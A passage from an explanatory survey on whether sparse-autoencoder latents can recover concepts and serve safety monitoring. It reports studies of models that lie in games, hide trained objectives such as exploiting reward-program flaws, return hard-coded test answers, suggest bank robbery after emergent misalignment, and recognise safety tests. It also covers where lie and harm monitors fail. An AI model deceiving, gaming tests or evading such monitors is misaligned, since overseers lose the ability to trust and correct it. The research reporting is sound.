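A wide SAE may also split a concept into narrow latents, as with the eleven latents for San Francisco in the largest Claude dictionary. To tell whether a concept has split or is missing, a researcher who knows its direction can try to reconstruct that direction from one latent, then two, then more. If a few latents are enough, the concept has probably split. If the error is still high after dozens, as with refusal in the web-text SAE, much of the concept is either missing or too scattered to be useful. Splitting does not necessarily lose information, but anyone monitoring the concept has to find all of its latents.

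### Features that do not fit one direction or one layer

Other features may not fit the SAE's assumption that each is a single direction. Engels and colleagues, cited by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, found that language models arrange some concepts in a circle. If a model placed the twelve months around a circle, an SAE could learn a perfectly specific latent for each month but none for the position in the year. A sign of this would be a group of related latents whose directions lie close to a single plane. Templeton and colleagues also thought it plausible that some features span several dimensions.

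A model can also spread a feature over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. They studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, partly because it combines the outputs of all earlier layers. But it doesn't include what later layers add, so an SAE in the middle of the model may capture only part of such a feature. If a probe reads the concept much better from a later layer, the researcher should try an SAE there. Changing the layer was one of the steps that helped in Othello.

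### When full recovery is possible

Even if every feature is a direction in the right layer, an SAE may not recover them all. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE that has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. The analysis assumes that features occur independently and equally often. If the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise the error, but the latents can still fire at the wrong strengths.

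One of their examples has the same geometry as the red, green and blue directions from the beginning of this topic. Take a brown made of 0.7 red, 0.5 green and 0.3 blue. The red latent receives its own 0.7 minus half of the green and half of the blue:

$$0.7 - 0.25 - 0.15 = 0.3$$

The same calculation gives 0 for green and −0.3 for blue, which ReLU turns into 0. So the SAE detects red only weakly and misses the other two colours.

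Some of this information was already missing from the SAE's input. Adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the point, so this brown lands on the same point as a mixture of 0.4 red and 0.2 green. But the SAE gets that simpler mixture wrong too. It again outputs 0.3 red and no green, even though a mixture of only two colours can be identified from its point.

Cui and colleagues proved that this SAE recovers every feature in the limit of extreme sparsity, where each feature is almost always absent and two almost never occur together. When a feature occurs alone, its latent activates at the right strength and all the others stay at zero. The theorem also requires at least as many latents as features, and an angle of at least 90 degrees between any two directions.

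Language models are far from meeting these conditions. Dozens of latents or more are usually active on a token, and real features are often correlated. The condition on angles also allows at most 2d features in a space with d dimensions, which is 4,608 features for Gemma 2 2B, with its 2,304 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not cover strong superposition, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. In a test with 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, too many to meet the angle condition, latents responded to fewer features as sparsity increased, but this trend does not guarantee full recovery.

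### Wider dictionaries

The simplest remedy for rare and merged features is a wider dictionary. But as the dictionary widens, sensitivity and agreement between training runs tend to fall, and absorption increases in most designs. A team might therefore find a latent for a rare danger in one training run and not in the next.

Making autoencoders wider is also unlikely to be a practical solution on its own. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model took, and they called for much more efficient methods.

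### Adding text about the concept

Changing the training text can take far fewer resources. In a comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one of Huben's co-authors recommended training on many texts containing the features of interest. In the co-author's experiment, an SAE trained only on chess data learned only chess latents.

In September 2024, Anthropic reported that its researchers had looked for latents specific to bioweapons in the 34M Claude dictionary and found few. The most relevant concerned resources for making items such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training data, the most useful latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, such as helping a virus evade defences. Another important latent concerned dispersing viral particles. The report was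 an informal note without figures, so it does not show what share of the missing concepts appeared.

The frequency rule allows a rough comparison between adding examples of a concept and widening the dictionary. Suppose a concept occurs once per billion tokens and the SAE trains on 10 billion. To reach the 34M dictionary's threshold of about 83 mentions per billion tokens, the training data would need about 830 mentions instead of 10. Widening the dictionary instead would take nearly 7,000 times as much computing power. However, the rule comes from the names of things in natural text, and repetitive synthetic examples might only teach the SAE to recognise their style.

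Extra text on one subject can make the SAE worse at others. In the refusal experiment, the chat SAE explained 74% of the variance on web text, compared with 81% for the SAE trained on web text. Replacing the model's activations with the chat SAE's reconstructions also harmed the model's predictions on web text more than twice as much as using the web SAE's. Specificity measured on the enriched text will also look too high, because the concept is more common there than in ordinary use. The researcher also has to know which concept to add, so this remedy helps little with dangers nobody has thought of.

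### SAEs for one subject

A team can go further and devote a whole SAE to one subject. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by further training existing SAEs. For physics, they started with a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers and used a search model to find 13.9 million tokens of related text on the web. They then continued training a 16,384-latent SAE on that text.

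To test whether this helped with rare concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. The specialised SAE's lists included significantly more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the lists from an SAE trained further on general text. This is only indirect evidence of better recall, because a latent can promote a word without firing reliably on texts about it.

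They also measured the effect of missing latents on a practical task. A classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed latents related to gender and measured accuracy on the group for which the classifier did worst, such as male nurses:

| SAEs | General | Specialised |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
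| Only 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| All latents, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |

The second row simulates a dictionary with many missing features, and specialised training made up for most of the loss. But when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the latents of the full-width SAEs, the advantage nearly disappeared. The method's search will also find the wrong text if the initial sample represents the subject badly.

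*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same idea to medicine, using SAEs with the same capacity as several from Gemma Scope. Their latents were more specific and interpretable than Gemma Scope's medical latents. Because the medical SAEs left little variance unexplained, the paper also concludes that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a subject requires. That inference is weak, because an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features, as Korznikov and colleagues found in their artificial tests.

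### Giving rare errors more weight

Specialised training still favours the most common concepts within the subject. Muhamed and colleagues therefore changed how the loss combines errors from different tokens. Instead of the average, they used a "tilted" loss, which gives more weight to the largest ones. If token i has loss Lᵢ and there are N tokens, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

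A higher t puts more weight on the tokens with the highest loss. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token about a rare concept has a loss of 10. Halving the rare token's loss lowers the average loss only from 1.009 to 1.004, but it lowers the tilted loss with t = 1 from about 3.2 to 1.1.

In their physics and toxicity experiments, SAEs trained this way covered more rare tokens, and the effect grew with t. Their latents also fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this tradeoff as better recall but lower precision and less fine control. They suggest labelling the latents associated with rare concepts and investigating whenever one fires strongly, which would suit a team that can tolerate some false alarms. The tilted loss also takes more computation and can make training unstable. Another risk is that the tokens with the largest errors include garbled text as well as rare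 concepts.

Cui and colleagues changed the weights for a different purpose, to reduce the damage from interference between features. Their method puts more weight on the parts of the activation vector that seem to represent fewer features. On Pythia-160M, this raised interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The higher scores are evidence of clearer latents, but they don't measure how many features the SAE found. The method could even worsen recall for features in the crowded parts of the vector, because errors there count for less.

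### Other designs

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. For example, the groups might be the first 128 latents, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. Because the first group must work alone, latents outside it cannot take over the specific cases of a general latent inside it. But the inner groups are in effect very narrow SAEs, so they are more prone to hedging.

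In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance it against absorption by giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting SAEs did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including probing with a few latents, and still scored well on absorption. The method didn't eliminate either problem, and no single weight suits every feature.

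A Matryoshka SAE doesn't ensure better recall of rare features. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, it found somewhat more features of medium frequency than the other designs but missed some of the most common ones. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares designs on about 9,000 known directions. In a setting without a long tail of rare features, Matryoshka scored 0.17 out of 1 on one measure of recovery, compared with 0.55 for BatchTopK, 0.61 for TopK and 0.78 for ReLU. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, scored 0.98.

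By contrast, Matryoshka came first on *SynthSAEBench*, where many features form hierarchies it was designed to handle. The best design therefore depends on how a model's features are organised, which nobody knows for a real language model. A team looking for a particular concept would do better to train several designs and test each on that concept than to rely on a general ranking.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the output

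None of these designs distinguishes features that change the model's answers from those that barely affect them. One could instead penalise reconstruction errors according to their effect on the output. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. Templeton and colleagues mention "Attribution SAEs", which would use gradients to learn rare features from less data.

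If the loss isn't weighted by effect on the output, the comma latent reduces it about 10,000 times as much as the nerve-agent latent does. If nerve agents affect the output 1,000 times as much per token and the weighting fully reflects this, the ratio falls to about 10. A somewhat wider dictionary or some extra text could then make up the remaining difference.

This would still not help with a feature that never affects the output on the training text, such as one that detects a secret password. It could also make the SAE miss information that the model represents but does not use in its output. An auditor checking whether a model is hiding something may need that information, so an SAE trained this way could be better for explaining the model's answers but worse for finding what they omit.

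## What happened when latents were used for safety work

Researchers have since tried latents on safety tasks that matter independently of SAEs, such as recognising harmful requests, catching lies and working out what is wrong with a model. They can compare latents with simpler methods on these tasks, and linear probes have been the hardest to beat.

### Recognising harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents could be used to detect harmful requests. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful even if it came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful passage. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks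 that were absent from the training data.

A linear probe, which can use every entry of the activation vector, had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not even fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less chance than a linear probe of picking up accidental patterns in the training data.

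Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also have latents for accidental patterns in the data, which a probe could pick up as easily as those for harm. They guessed that several explanations were true at once.

One of their measurements suggests that the SAE did lose some of the information a linear probe uses, leaving it in the reconstruction error. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the active latents. Its AUROC was only 0.002 below that of a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 below for unfamiliar prompts.

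This use depended on dictionary recall for one concept and on the specificity and sensitivity of the latents closest to it. AUROC combines specificity and sensitivity over all thresholds, so a company cannot tell from it how many harmful requests a monitor would miss.

The result led the team to give SAE research a lower priority, but other researchers disputed what it showed. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. Nanda replied that he would have been happy with a small gap, but he took a large one to mean that the SAE had not found the right concepts. A reader in the same discussion suggested that the model might represent harm in a way that is close to the human concept but not identical. A latent could capture that representation perfectly and still perform worse than a probe trained on human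 labels. The reader proposed using latents to predict whether the model would refuse, as a fairer test of whether the SAE had found a model feature.

### One hundred and thirteen tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on a wider range of concepts than harmful intent, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods improved performance. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and measured it on separate test data. They picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no average benefit when training data was very scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled.

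SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of tasks when they used latents from only the last token in a text, and on 19.6% when they used latents from every token. When the researchers also let the baselines use every token, the share fell to 8.7%. In a later post, *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

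One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Templeton and colleagues found many latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that do respond to the same concept in several languages, but because not all latents do, a safety team has to test each one in each language it cares about.

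A latent did better than the probes on another task, which used a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and it often fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from about 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than the linear probe did. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, whereas the SAE had learned the latent without any labels.

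### Lie detectors

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a lie detector trained on 1,598 latents whose descriptions contain words such as "lie" or "deceit". It caught most lies with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but catching more than 99% of them required a false positive rate above 10%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how common lies are. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is a lie and the detector checks a million answers. The share of lies caught at the strict setting, 60%, is an assumption:

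| Setting | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1% false positives) | 600 of 1,000 | 999 | 38% |
| Lenient (10% false positives) | 990 of 1,000 | 99,900 | 1% |

The researchers mainly used the detector to label answers while training another model. In that setting, they measured and varied the detector's sensitivity, the share of lies it caught. When sensitivity was lower, the trained model lied much more often.

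Linear probes also have this problem with thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, such as making up results. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something, but with one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. At the 2% rate, an honest run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

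### Latents labelled "deception"

Picking a latent because it is labelled "deception" and waiting for it to fire is riskier than training a lie detector on examples, which can learn which latents matter. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested the label-based approach with a game in which a player with a secret role can win by lying about it. All 38 language models they tried lied at least once. They then examined Gemma Scope latents while the model lied. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most cases. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

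Changing the strength of more than 100 latents with labels related to deception did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, even when such latents were set to their minimum. By contrast, suppressing a latent for bananas did keep the model from mentioning them.

The study was small, with two to 30 trials per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. But it is one of the few attempts to measure the right quantity, the probability that a latent fires given that the model is lying. That probability was low for most of the labelled latents.

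The latents may still have worked correctly. A latent gets its label from the texts on which it fires, and texts about betrayal usually say that someone betrayed someone. A model that falsely claims to be a Liberal in a game produces an ordinary sentence with no such words. A latent for stories about deceit could therefore have perfect specificity and sensitivity for its own concept and still not fire when the model lies.

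The opposite mistake is also possible, because a latent can affect whether a model keeps a secret without having much to do with lying. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied the small model Qwen3-4B with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. They gave the model a random code word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. Suppressing ten latents made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Strengthening the same latents made it withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it.

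Lim and colleagues call these "deception features", but the results are good evidence about secrecy and weak evidence about lying. Their definition of deception was withholding information on a user's explicit instructions, which would include a bank clerk refusing to read out a customer's password. The two most influential latents concerned secrets and obscuring information, much like the one latent that fired reliably in the game.

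One way to avoid misleading labels is to choose latents by what the model does. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares a model's activations under instructions to answer truthfully and instructions to deceive. The latents with the largest differences in activation separated the two cases almost completely. However, the instructions also differ, so such a latent might activate when a model is told to lie but not when it lies unprompted.

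DeLeeuw and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in a second experiment, on insider trading. They ignored the labels and compared all the latents on prompts that led a model to trade illegally with those on prompts that led it to refuse. The two groups separated clearly, and they saw this as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. But the latents that differed most concerned quantity fields in data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so these latents may simply have detected that a trade was under way.

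Linear probes have trouble with unfamiliar lies as well. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one set of lies and tested them on others. These are the results for a standard linear probe two thirds of the way through the model Mistral Small 3.1:

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Share of lies caught | AUROC of a probe trained on that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
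| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| A wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe nearly always ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In the third row, it probably caught 76% of the lies only because it also flagged most of the honest answers. The probes in the last column read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its answer had been deceptive. Their high scores show the activations contained information about deception, at least after such a question.

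Moustafa and colleagues compared latents with ordinary activations for detecting lies in Gemma 2 27B and got similar results from both. The choice of training lies mattered more than the choice between latents and activations. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at this task. On this evidence, latents detect lies no better than linear probes, and neither reliably detects lies that differ from its training examples.

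### Looking for a hidden objective

All of these tests began with an already chosen concept, but investigators in an audit do not know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and other Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it.

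*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. SAEs at first seemed the best tool for part of the work. But Marks later said that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, had proved a good alternative, and that the training data had been easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

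An audit needs only one clue to succeed, so we can infer little from this result about how much of the model the dictionary covered. Estimating the chance that an SAE supplies a clue would require auditing many models with different hidden problems.

*AuditBench* provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or inventing citations, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour.

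The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue.

Latents did help in some cases. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and eight of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. The researchers chose this example because the SAE made a difference. Three other tools did better on it, with 14 or 15 successes.

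Another case shows that having the right latent isn't always enough. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE produced a direct clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed. The study measured how often audits succeeded, which depends on both the latents and how the investigator uses them. It did not report how many of the 14 behaviours had a relevant latent, so readers can't tell how many failures were caused by poor dictionary recall.

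### The toxic persona

The most successful use of latents for discovery has been in research on emergent misalignment. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One version of GPT-4o, trained on bad car advice, suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

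They wanted to know what had changed inside the model, and they narrowed down the possibilities in stages:

1. They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and measured each latent's average activation on 44 test questions, before and after the harmful training.
2. They selected 1,000 of the latents whose activations had increased.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly made it give malicious answers without becoming incoherent. Suppressing these ten in the misaligned models reduced such answers.
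4. They read the texts on which the ten fired.

The most influential latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, fired on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Several of the other latents concerned sarcasm. This suggested that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthened the malicious ones. Someone who searched only for latents about cars or insecure code might never have thought of this explanation.

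Here too, one clue could have been enough. Several related latents turned up, so the researchers might still have found a clue if the most important latent had been missing.

The researchers could also separate all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones by the change in the toxic persona latent. Specificity and sensitivity were both 100%, measured over models instead of texts. But the researchers had ranked the latents partly by how they changed in nine of the misaligned models, so the test was not fully independent.

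The latent also seemed to give an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared only when around 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A model trained on 5% bad data might be slightly misaligned in a way the questions didn't detect. Or the latent might have responded to the bad data itself, which would be a false alarm for anyone using it to predict malicious behaviour. Either way, the warning would be useful to someone checking a training set.

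Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the behaviour, a language model could grade it, and the additional training was short. They also ranked the latents using only the training examples, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person could have read 100 descriptions, but would also have had to recognise which mattered.

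A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), shows how that step can narrow a search. The researchers subtracted changes that came merely from training on a subject, which is a useful control. But after ranking the latents, they selected them by hand and gave priority to descriptions of jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and sarcasm. This makes sense for studying a known problem, but in a search for new dangers it would favour latents that already look dangerous and could leave out one whose description looks harmless.

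### Latents as evidence that a model is safe

Companies have begun to include such findings in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes latents that became more active on safety tests as training went on. Some concerned fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model recognised the tests as artificial. When researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Anthropic took this as evidence that recognising the tests explained part, but not all, of the model's good behaviour.

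This argument is based on latents that fired, so it depends mainly on their specificity. A latent for suspicious content could fire on a scenario about fraud whether or not the model suspects a test. Suppressing the representation and watching how the model's behaviour changes gives better evidence of whether it suspects a test than the latent's label does.

If no such latent had become more active, that would have been much weaker evidence, as the earlier calculation on silence showed.

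Even a latent with a perfect record of detecting one kind of misalignment can miss another. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make its answers less accurate. Strengthening other latents, including one for sarcasm and satire, did reduce accuracy. Different kinds of bad training data also activated different combinations of latents. A company that saw no change in the toxic persona latent would therefore have some evidence against one kind of misalignment, but little evidence that the model had not learned to mislead people about facts.

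### Known and unknown concepts

These mixed results fit a distinction that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) drew between two kinds of task in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. In some tasks, a person starts with a concept and wants to detect or change it. In others, the person wants to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline. They argue that most negative results for SAEs come from tasks with known concepts, and that SAEs are especially useful for finding unknown ones. Three of them also wrote the theory of atomic features.

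Their explanation for the negative results is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. Someone who already knows the concept can also collect examples of it, or just ask a language model to look for it. None of these methods will produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

They also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. Suppose a latent for surprise fires on only 40% of surprising headlines, but its activity predicts clicks. A researcher can take "surprise" as a hypothesis, have people or a language model label all the headlines, and check whether surprising ones get more clicks. This check doesn't use the latent, so its low sensitivity does not affect the result. A monitor that relied on the same latent would keep missing 60% of cases.

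Peng and colleagues cite a study that used latents to find which properties of chatbot answers predict human preferences in training data. The study found that people often preferred toxic answers, which a developer would want to know before training a model on those preferences.

The distinction fits the cases above fairly well. The studies of harmful intent, the 113 tasks and lie detection all started from known concepts, and latents did no better than linear probes overall. Latents did find the toxic persona, which was an unknown concept. The two negative studies also contain small discoveries. When Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, one of the best was a latent that responded to question marks. It separated the prompts well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear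 probe too.

Other methods have also succeeded at discovery, so the success of SAEs does not show that they are the best tool for it. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their datasets by looking at the texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores. Semantic search worked well in the hidden-objective audit, and the best tools in *AuditBench* did not need access to the model's activations. Wang and colleagues reported faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods for studying activations, but this was their experience in one project, not a controlled comparison.

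Checking a hypothesis also cannot reveal concepts that have no latent. Missing some concepts may be acceptable in research, where a few new findings are still worth having. An auditor who finds four of ten hidden problems has done something useful, but cannot call the model safe.

Marks would add known problems for which nobody can collect clean examples, which do not fit neatly on either side. He thought more of interpretability's value lies in these problems than in discovering ones that nobody expected, which he estimated at only about 35% of the value. For example, it might be hard to find data that distinguishes a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Without such data, nobody can train a linear probe to tell them apart, but a person might recognise the relevant latents from their descriptions.

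Marks and others removed gender-related latents from a classifier that used gender to guess people's professions, and they did so without any labels for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which Marks took as a sign that the task had been easier than he expected. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that teams would often lack labeled data, since a team that has the resources to interpret a model can usually create the data. A team that does lack it will have to rely on the labels of its latents, and the experiments on deception show how misleading those labels can be.
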